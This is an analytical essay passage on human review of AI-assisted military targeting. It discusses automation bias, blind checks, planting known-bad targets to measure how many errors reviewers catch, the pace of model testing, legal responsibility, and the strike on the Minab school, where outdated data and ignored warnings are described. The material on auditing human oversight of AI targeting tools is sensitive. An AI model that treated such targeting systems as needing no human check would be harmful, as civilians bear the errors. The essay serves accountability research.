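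Officers can also record their own judgment before seeing the software's answer. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) found that making people engage with a problem in ways like this reduced their reliance on wrong AI advice, compared with explaining the advice. Participants liked the most effective designs least. But the volunteers in the robot experiments had also committed to an answer first, and more than half the time they dropped it when the robot disagreed. Recording a judgment first is therefore a more reliable way to document over-reliance than to prevent it. If an officer writes "bus depot", sees Maven's label "headquarters" and then approves the strike, an inspector can see that the officer changed position and ask what new evidence there was.

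Nobody can form an independent view of two hundred ranked sites before opening the list, but a headquarters could pick one nomination in ten at random for a blind check, in which a reviewer assesses the site before seeing its ranking. At the Iran campaign's average of 340 targets a day, the 34 daily checks would take less than six hours in total at ten minutes each.

Unlike a minimum time per target, a cap on targets per reviewer lets the officer decide how to divide the shift. A cap of 40 in eight hours allows an average of 12 minutes each, and the officer can spend two minutes on an easy case and an hour on a doubtful one. When nominations exceed the cap, the commander has to find more reviewers or strike fewer targets. But a cap doesn't make an indifferent officer careful. The officer who spent 20 seconds on each of Lavender's names handled dozens a day in well under an hour of work, so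 a cap of 40 would hardly have changed that routine.

Requiring a reason for approval would remove some of the imbalance that makes refusing harder than agreeing, but officers would soon learn to paste in a standard sentence or ask the language model to write one. The Tesla driver in that first fatal crash similarly ignored several alerts to keep hands on the wheel. A narrow question is harder to answer without looking, so the form could ask for the date of the newest image the officer opened and one thing visible in it that supports the nomination. If that image is several years old, the officer has found a problem of the kind suspected in the Minab school strike.

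These changes could interact in unexpected ways, which is a reason to test people and software together. Shoker and Dorsey, in *Testing the Limits*, argue for evaluating the model, data, interface, operators, command structure and pace as a whole. Companies mostly test models in static conditions that reveal little about how an officer would use them under pressure. A proper trial might have working teams review 400 old target nominations at wartime speed, using two versions of the interface, after investigators have established which nominations were correct. It should measure how many wrong targets get through with each version and how many valid ones are lost. A model with a better benchmark score could still do worse in such a trial if its summaries are more persuasive when they are wrong.

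The Pentagon's published evidence is about speed. In its annual report on civilian protection, the Pentagon says that an AI assistant cut the time needed to validate information about civilians by 97% in an Army exercise. A commander cannot tell from this figure whether the assistant protects civilians without also knowing how many mistakes were made with and without it.

### Hiding known errors in the queue

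A headquarters can measure how often its reviewers catch errors by planting known-bad targets among the real nominations. If reviewers catch 12 of 20 planted targets, the estimated catch rate is 60%, but the 95% interval runs from roughly 36% to 81%, so they may be missing most errors or catching four in five. Planting more targets narrows the range.

| Planted | Caught | Estimated catch rate | 95% interval |
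|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 12 | 60% | 36% to 81% |
| 50 | 30 | 60% | 45% to 74% |
| 100 | 60 | 60% | 50% to 70% |
| 200 | 120 | 60% | 53% to 67% |

If the score rose from 12 to 15 out of 20 after a new course, the improvement could easily be luck. The headquarters would need about 150 planted targets before the course and another 150 after it to have an 80% chance of detecting a true rise from 60% to 75%. One cell might need months to collect that many, but several cells could pool their results.

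The test can also help give a rough estimate of how many errors the software makes, which rejection counts alone cannot do. If reviewers also rejected 30 real nominations that investigators confirmed were wrong, and they catch 60% of errors, there were probably about 50 errors in total, and about 20 got through. Because the 60% comes from only 20 planted targets, its interval is wide, and the number that got through could be anywhere from 7 to 53.

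Airports have for years used software that projects a false image of a weapon or bomb onto the X-ray of a real bag, then tells the screener it was a test as soon as they have made a decision. The false images are used to score screeners, but they also give them more targets to find. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, found that volunteers missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one in a hundred did. Planted errors may therefore make reviewers more alert to real ones, and a catch rate measured during heavy testing will overstate the rate after testing stops.

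Testing reviewers with planted errors is harder in targeting than in airport screening, because a gun has a recognisable shape, whereas a nomination based on an outdated map looks exactly like a good one. If the planted errors are easier to spot than the real ones, the scores will overstate how well reviewers catch real errors. Reviewers could also score 100% by rejecting everything, so the staff who run the test have to plant known-good targets as well and count how many the reviewers reject.

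The worst risk is that a planted target is attacked. Its coordinates must be plausible, or reviewers will recognise it, so people may live there. Staff could reduce the risk by planting errors only at the validation stage, with software that removes each one as soon as the analyst signs and a second lock that stops it from reaching a weapon. A more cautious commander could run the test on a separate copy of the queue, though reviewers who know they are on a training system will probably try harder than they would in live operations.

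### Setting the limits in advance

Some writers think this effort goes into the wrong stage. Michael Santoro, a management professor who writes on AI governance, argues in an essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point that a last-second human override is the least reliable way to correct a targeting system. His example is a white van in a combat zone where intelligence has linked a white van to a threat. If the cues a soldier would use to judge the van are systematic, engineers can build them into a model. If the situation is too new for a model trained on extensive data, a frightened and exhausted soldier will probably not read it better.

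Every targeting system also has to balance missed threats against mistaken attacks. Santoro wants commanders and lawyers to set that balance beforehand, through doctrine and rules of engagement, so that it does not depend on who is on shift. Operators would watch for signs that the whole system is going wrong, such as a drift in the kinds of target it selects, and step in when they see them. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) similarly calls brittleness and opacity design problems that operators cannot fix.

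A commander who wants fewer mistaken strikes can probably achieve more by raising the score threshold for targets than by training every reviewer, though this would also produce fewer targets. If the scores are accurate and the threshold is 80%, 20 of every 100 people who score right at the threshold are wrongly identified, and a reviewer who catches half of these errors leaves 10. With a threshold of 95%, only 5 of every 100 people at the threshold are wrongly identified, even before review.

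The argument against human override is weaker when the reviewer has time and separate evidence. Santoro's argument concerns an operator under extreme time pressure who knows nothing that the system does not, and a well-designed review avoids both conditions. About two-thirds of the targets in the Iran campaign were not dynamic, so staff should have had more than a few seconds for many of them. Careful settings also cannot correct false data. If a 95% score is based on a map that predates a school, the score is wrong, and somebody has to look at a newer image to discover the error.

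People's failures in combat are not enough to justify preferring a machine's judgment to theirs. *We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026) argues for human judgment while acknowledging in its title that soldiers make mistakes. It opens with a 27-hour firefight that Ramos's Ranger platoon fought in Afghanistan in 2009.

Experience in aviation suggests that either approach can work if an organisation applies it consistently. Airbus sets hard limits that stop a pilot from flying the aircraft into danger, while Boeing warns the pilot but allows an override, and both have good safety records. Boeing's worst recent failure came when it added software to the 737 Max that could push the nose down, and did not properly explain this design change. Many pilots did not understand the software, and two crashes killed 346 people.

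Limits set in advance also need updating when people change how they use the system. Assaad and Dorsey (2025), in *Designing Lawful Military AI*, call Maven's move from video analysis to targeting "intention creep" and argue that such a change should trigger a new legal review. Santoro's monitors would face the same difficulty, since they can recognise drift only if somebody has established what normal performance is, including its usual number of errors. The hidden-error test would provide some of that information.

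### A new model every month

Testing new models and retraining reviewers take time, and current policy allows little of it. Hegseth's January memo, which sets out the Department of War's AI strategy, makes deployment within 30 days of public release a primary criterion for buying new models. Within that month, the Pentagon has to install the model on classified networks, test it and teach reviewers where it goes wrong.

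*How to Keep Generative AI from Crashing in Combat* (Levinson, 2025) proposes a testing and review process that a small unit could carry out in that time. One expert in the unit's own subject would keep 20 to 50 test cases for each task, rerun them whenever the model or prompt changed, and check every product before it left the team. This needs few resources and is much better than nothing. But even if a model passes all 50 cases, its true error rate could be almost 6%. The unit would need about 300 cases without a mistake to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%. The cases also test only the model, so the unit would still not know whether its reviewers notice the remaining errors.

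The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in weapon systems* (Directive 3000.09) requires a new senior review of an autonomous weapon if changes to its algorithms or intended targets take it outside what officials previously approved. Replacing the language model behind Maven's summaries does not trigger that review, because Maven only makes recommendations.

NSPM-11 calls for the most advanced models to be available "without delay", but also for AI that is reliable and controllable. Kane and Chaudhry attribute to it a 30-day deployment mandate that appears only in Hegseth's memo. Their complaint that NSPM-11 names no office responsible for assurance and provides no money is largely fair, although it did order the defence secretary and the director of national intelligence to submit standard testing methods by 3 October. Those methods may stay classified. NSPM-11 defines "controllability" as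 the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action, which is closer to Santoro's monitoring than to a person examining each target.

The Pentagon's performance measures may matter more than its statements about assurance. The January memo requires monthly reports on how fast its priority AI projects deploy and how quickly they operate. Future funding will depend mainly on how much people use a system and its effect on the mission. One project is to build AI agents for battle management, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". A programme manager who added a blind check or a cap on targets would worsen the speed figures, and the memo's public text does not require a catch rate that might justify the delay.

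Cuts to civilian-protection staff have made that rate harder to obtain. The Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which the Pentagon set up to study and reduce civilian harm, went from roughly 40 people in January 2025 to nine at the end of the year, a fall of about 78% (Shoker and Dorsey give two-thirds). They add that Hegseth ordered a second "ruthless review" of the military's lawyers during the war with Iran. Hidden-error tests and courses built on real mistakes both need examples of targets that turned out to be wrong. Finding those examples requires investigating past strikes to learn who was in the building and why the file was wrong, and the Pentagon now has far fewer people to do that.

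## Who answers when review fails

An investigation into why a target file was wrong can also establish who was at fault. If nobody has to answer for the error, an officer can save time by skipping a review without risking a penalty. Several people and institutions may have to answer for a bad strike, and the law applies a different standard to each.

### Responsibility and its standards

Suppose the missile launcher beside the warehouse was actually a drilling rig, and the strike killed its crew. The analyst who validated the nomination without opening the imagery may be guilty of dereliction of duty under US military law. Neglect is enough for that offence, even without intent to harm, but a prosecutor would have to show that the analyst had a duty to open the imagery. A phrase like "appropriate levels of human judgment" hardly establishes that duty. A written procedure requiring a second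 source would make the offence much easier to prove.

The commander who approved the strike answers for the order. Attacking people known to be civilians is a war crime, but an honest and reasonable mistake is not. The case is harder when the commander suspected the file was out of date and struck anyway. The international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that recklessness could be enough for the crime of wilfully attacking civilians, but that negligence could not. The founding treaty of the International Criminal Court generally requires intent and knowledge, and the United States has never joined it.

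Under the separate doctrine of command responsibility, commanders can be guilty of crimes that their subordinates committed without orders. The commander must have had effective control over the subordinates, known or had reason to know of their crimes, and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. The US Supreme Court accepted the principle in 1946, in the case of Tomoyuki Yamashita, a Japanese general whose troops had massacred civilians in the Philippines.

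The doctrine of command responsibility suits a general who ignores reports of a massacre, but it is hard to apply when several people and programs each contribute part of an error. For example, an analyst might file a correction in a system not connected to the target database, a language model might turn the old entry into a confident paragraph, and a planner might click past a warning. The commander controls the planner, but probably not the analyst, who works for another agency, and certainly not the model's maker. Each person may have been careless, but criminal law does not combine several small faults into a large one. Since none of them meant to attack civilians, there may be no subordinate's crime for the commander to answer for.

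Knowledge is also harder to prove. A commander who has read that one nomination in ten is wrong knows that some strikes will hit the wrong people, but not which strikes. It is far from settled whether approving such a list counts as recklessness.

A state is responsible for what its forces do, even if no individual is guilty. If its forces failed to take feasible precautions, the state owes reparation. It must also investigate possible war crimes and prosecute the people responsible. Victims have few ways to enforce these duties against the United States, which has often made condolence payments without admitting liability.

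The supplier is probably the hardest party to hold liable. American courts protect military suppliers from claims over design defects if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the product met them, and the supplier disclosed any dangers it knew about but the government did not. It is unclear how this defence would apply to a language model, but the last condition gives suppliers a reason to disclose how their models fail.

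Santoro argues in an essay for the Modern War Institute that none of this is really new. The armed forces already distinguish between mistakes, negligence and intentional wrongdoing, and Santoro would apply the same distinctions to the people who design, buy and test AI systems. An engineer who ignored a known failure would be held more responsible than one who followed the rules in good faith. That is sensible, but many of the engineers work for companies and are not subject to military discipline, and somebody still has to find out what each person knew.

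### Blame for the last person to sign

When responsibility is hard to divide, the person whose name is on the approval is the easiest to blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone". Just as the front of a car crumples to protect the passengers, a human operator can absorb the blame for a system they barely controlled.

Approval gates could make it harder to identify everyone responsible for a failed review, because they record who signed off but not who halved the night shift or told the targeting cell to clear its queue by morning.

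The four conditions for real review also provide a fair test of blame. A reviewer who had time, separate evidence, competence and the authority to refuse, but signed without looking, should answer for it. If any of these was missing, the people who could have provided it should answer first. Almost any officer can claim to have been rushed, but an investigator can check that claim against the number of nominations in the queue at the time.

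### The school in Minab

Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) reports that two American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran, during lessons on the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the Iran war. The number of missiles is less certain in other accounts. The school shared a block with buildings of the Revolutionary Guard's navy, which a legal analysis in Just Security describes as a lawful target.

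The Minab prosecutor's final count is 156 dead, including 120 pupils, 26 teachers and seven parents. Of the dead pupils, 73 were boys, although many reports call the school a girls' school. Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* reports that a United Nations inquiry attributes at least 178 civilian deaths to two American strikes that day, including 22 in the town of Lamerd. That leaves at least 156 in Minab, which is consistent with the prosecutor's count.

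Other totals vary. International Business Times' *A UN Report Said The US Likely Committed A War Crime* (2026) gives at least 157 dead, 123 of them children. In March, *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (Bowman, Lonsdorf and Brumfiel, 2026) gave at least 165, and The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026) at least 175. Iranian state media's figure is 168, which Gulf News presents as the total. KSL's *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence* presents it as the number of children and adds 14 teachers, for a total of 182. Some of the higher totals may therefore count the teachers twice.

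Satellite images from 2013 showed the school and the naval base in a single compound, and images from 2016 showed a fence between them and a separate entrance for the school, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). By 2018, commercial images showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch.

An American intelligence analyst noticed the changes in 2019 and recorded them in a digital tool. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times investigation, reports that nobody had linked this tool to the official target database. That database, known as MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entries, and its automated replacement is years behind schedule. Staff reviewed the building several times without updating its entry, and Central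 Command used that entry to produce the strike coordinates.

American doctrine includes an optional step called target vetting, in which staff check the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official found it unthinkable that a commander would skip this step on the first day of a campaign, but it is unclear whether Central Command vetted its targets. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who once led Project Maven, said that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also called targeting a moribund career field, and as early as 2017 he could barely find people to fill its jobs. Some of the responsibility therefore falls on the leaders who let the field decline.

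### What is known about AI's part

In September, American media reported that Pentagon investigators blamed flawed intelligence, outdated imagery and overreliance on AI for the attack on an Iranian primary school. Some Central Command staff had expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent information about possible targets, according to 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese summary of the coverage. A Palantir spokesperson responded that the company was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it.

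In July, three sources had given CNN a different account, according to The New Arab. They said that the Pentagon's target-development platform displayed repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, and that senior officials ignored them for "expediency".

Both accounts could be true. A program can easily warn that an entry is ten years old. It would have to compare the entry with newer images or other records to detect that a naval building has become a school, and staff may have assumed that Maven did this. It is also unclear whether the warnings appeared in Maven or in another program. Blame depends on what each person knew. Staff who misunderstood what Maven could do needed better training, whereas an official who saw a warning and overrode it knowingly risked other people's lives.

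No public evidence shows whether Maven or Claude put the school on the target list, ranked it, or wrote a summary that a reviewer read. The old entry could have caused the strike without any AI, since a planner working from a printed list would have chosen the same building. Branka Marijan, a researcher at the Canadian think tank CIGI, writes in *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?* that outdated intelligence, rather than AI, was likely responsible. The later reports suggest that the outdated intelligence and the AI were connected, because people who trusted the software to catch old data had less reason to check for it themselves.

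### Nine months of inquiry

A US official told the Associated Press that the military had evidence almost immediately that the school had been struck (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). President Trump nevertheless blamed Iran at first. By 11 March, a preliminary assessment had found the United States at fault, and the Pentagon had opened a formal investigation.

The Pentagon gave the case to a general from outside Central Command but has not named the general. Members of Congress said that the general submitted a first report in April and that Central Command had kept it since, according to CNN's account on KEYT. Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026) reports that Central Command's head, Admiral Brad Cooper, said in May that the inquiry was "coming to an end". Egypt Independent reported that an official later attributed the delay to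 the number of failures, which went back years and involved several layers of the process. In October, Bloomberg reported that Hegseth's advisers had told staff not to expect publication before the midterm elections on 3 November, although the report had been nearly finished for months.

By early December the Pentagon had apparently neither published the report nor announced any discipline. By contrast, after an American aircraft destroyed a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in October 2015 and killed 42 people, the Pentagon published its findings within seven months and disciplined 16 people, though it brought no criminal charges.

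The Defense Intelligence Agency would normally do its own detailed analysis of such a strike, but by early July nobody had asked it to. It had reviewed an earlier attack on Iran's nuclear sites without waiting for a request. That review undercut Trump's claims of success, and the agency's director, General Jeffrey Kruse, later lost his job. Other officials could easily have concluded that an unwelcome review could damage their careers. The agency also had a stake in the findings on Minab, since it runs the database with the old entry.

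Researchers writing in Just Security found that senior leaders' signals can shape the scope and outcome of a military investigation. One retired service member told them that the command environment shapes "what the commander deems worthy of inquiry". An outside general was appointed to reduce this influence, but that does little good if the command under investigation can hold back the result.

The UN's fact-finding mission on Iran, a panel of independent experts, is the only official body to have published findings. In September it found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. It concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact, which rules out a stray missile but is consistent with an outdated entry. Anzalone (2026), in *UN Report*, quotes the mission's view that the United States acted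 "with the requisite mental element of recklessness" and that the failure to identify the school went "beyond mere negligence".

This largely avoids the problem of divided fault, because the mission attributed the recklessness to the United States as a whole. A prosecutor would still have to identify a person who was reckless, and the officials who reportedly bypassed the warnings are the obvious people to investigate first. The mission's findings are not binding. The White House dismissed them, and the State Department said it gave them no credibility.

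Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) makes a narrower argument that is easier to defend. It treats using outdated intelligence as a failure to take all feasible precautions. A state can breach its duty to take those precautions even if no individual committed a crime.

Congress has applied pressure without much effect. More than 120 House Democrats asked Hegseth what role AI had played in the strike, according to Common Dreams' *Question for Hegseth*. Senators wrote letters, and in September Representative Thomas Massie filed a resolution to impeach Hegseth, citing the strike. The Senate's draft defence bill would withhold three-quarters of Hegseth's travel budget until the Pentagon hands over details, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senators Seek to Pressure Hegseth on Iran Girls' School Strike* (2026).

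### What could have caught the error

No content restriction in a language model would have detected that the database entry was out of date. The entry described a naval building, so a request to rank it would have looked like a request to rank any other naval building.

A different use of AI might have helped. Some targeting experts told the Los Angeles Times that software could compare target entries with public services such as Google Maps and flag anomalies for human review. Unlike a model's refusal, such a check would give reviewers more information. Somebody would still have to act on the flag, and at Minab people reportedly ignored the warnings they had.

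The existing human process failed too. The analyst who spotted the school in 2019 did what a reviewer should, but the correction never reached the people choosing targets. The simplest remedy would have been to check a recent image of each target. At ten minutes each, checking the first day's 1,000 targets would have taken about 167 hours, or one working day for 21 people, and planning had gone on for months. A commentary in Lawfare argues that the problem is a deeply flawed process for selecting targets, whether or not AI was part of it.

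That is a serious problem for the chain-of-command view, but its supporters can reply that the military controls everything that needs fixing. It can connect the databases, make vetting compulsory and require planners to give a reason for dismissing a warning. Former officials quoted in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) think the AI systems in the war largely worked as programmed, while the people behind them may have been unable to keep up. Commanders can slow the pace or add people without anyone else's permission.

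The case is also awkward for supporters of outside rules, because the law already required the military to verify its targets and another general duty would have added little. A statute could have helped if it had specified how recent the evidence must be, or given someone outside Central Command the right to see what went wrong.

According to Oliverio, witnesses at a congressional hearing on AI targeting on 16 September testified that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions. The Minab strike supports their testimony to the extent that a human chain of approval did not stop it. Early in the war, Mike Rogers, the Republican chair of the House Armed Services Committee, told NOTUS for its article *House Defense Committee Leaders Don’t Know How AI Is Being Used* that he could not say whether a person always approved strikes. "I'm not looking for detail like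 that," he said.

### The records an inquiry needs

Outsiders seldom learn whether AI played a part in a particular death. Marijan describes the case of Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student killed by an American strike in Iraq in 2024. He is the first publicly known victim of an airstrike in which officials have acknowledged AI-assisted targeting, and it took journalists at The Independent and the monitoring group Airwars to identify him. Marijan wants operators, commanders and legal advisers to document their decisions so that independent reviewers can trace them, which would require at least six kinds of record for a single target.

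| Record | Contents | Question about Minab |
|---|---|---|
| Data version | Date and source of each database entry and image, as they stood at the time of approval | How old was the newest image anyone used? |
| Model version | The models involved, their settings and the prompt | Did Claude or another model process the entry? |
| Output | The label, ranking, summary and warnings as they appeared on screen | Did the reviewers see a warning? |
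| Time spent | When each reviewer opened the nomination and its sources, and when each one signed | Did anyone look at the imagery? |
| Changes made | Edits, rejections and dismissed warnings, with the name of the person responsible | Who bypassed the warnings? |
| Reasons | A short explanation of each approval and each dismissed warning | What did "expediency" mean? |

The military has to save each summary when the model writes it, because a language model chooses its words partly at random and running the same prompt again may produce a different summary. It also needs to keep a copy of each model it retires, because under Hegseth's rapid replacement policy the version that wrote a summary could be gone before an inquiry begins. The records would need little storage. At 100 megabytes per target, those for all 13,000 targets in the Iran campaign would take up 1.3 terabytes, which fits on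 a portable drive.

The command that chose the targets should not hold the only copy. The software could automatically send one to the Pentagon's inspector general, who is outside the operational chain of command. The defence secretary can block the inspector general's inquiries into sensitive operations, although Congress must then receive notice. Cleared staff of the armed services committees should therefore have access too, as should the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress and criticised the target database in 2020.

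Bereaved families and the public could be told what caused the error, how old the data was, what role any AI played and what disciplinary action followed, though they can't expect to read raw intelligence. For now they have learned more from outsiders than from the Pentagon. Airwars' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike* describes how the group documented the names and ages of the dead while the Pentagon's findings were still unpublished.

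Commanders may object that officers will write less candidly if a prosecutor might read their reasons. Military aviation deals with this by running separate safety and legal inquiries after a crash and protecting what witnesses tell the safety inquiry. Targeting could do the same, giving both inquiries the automatic records of versions, times and dismissed warnings, but giving only the safety inquiry officers' candid accounts of their mistakes.

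### What the supplier can do after a breach

A supplier's main remedy is to end the contract, but it can do so only if it knows that the customer broke the terms. Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude on classified networks, so it would have had to learn of a breach from the press, a whistleblower or by asking questions. The question about the Venezuela operation had already increased the Pentagon's distrust of the company.

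Knowing everything about Minab would not have helped Anthropic much. Even if Claude had nominated the school, a commander's approval would have kept the strike within the company's two limits. Anthropic also no longer had any leverage from threatening to leave, because the government had dropped the company the afternoon before.

Ending a contract is also a blunt remedy. It does nothing for the families and does not affect the officers' careers. A customer with several suppliers can replace the model and keep the same database and habits, while the original supplier loses any chance to correct a fault in its product.

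A duty to report incidents would be more useful. The contract could require the Pentagon to tell a supplier within a fixed number of days if an inquiry finds that the supplier's product contributed to civilian deaths, and to let a cleared auditor read the relevant records. Palantir could then learn from an official finding, rather than the news, that officers expected Maven to flag outdated entries. It could add that check or make sure users know Maven lacks it.
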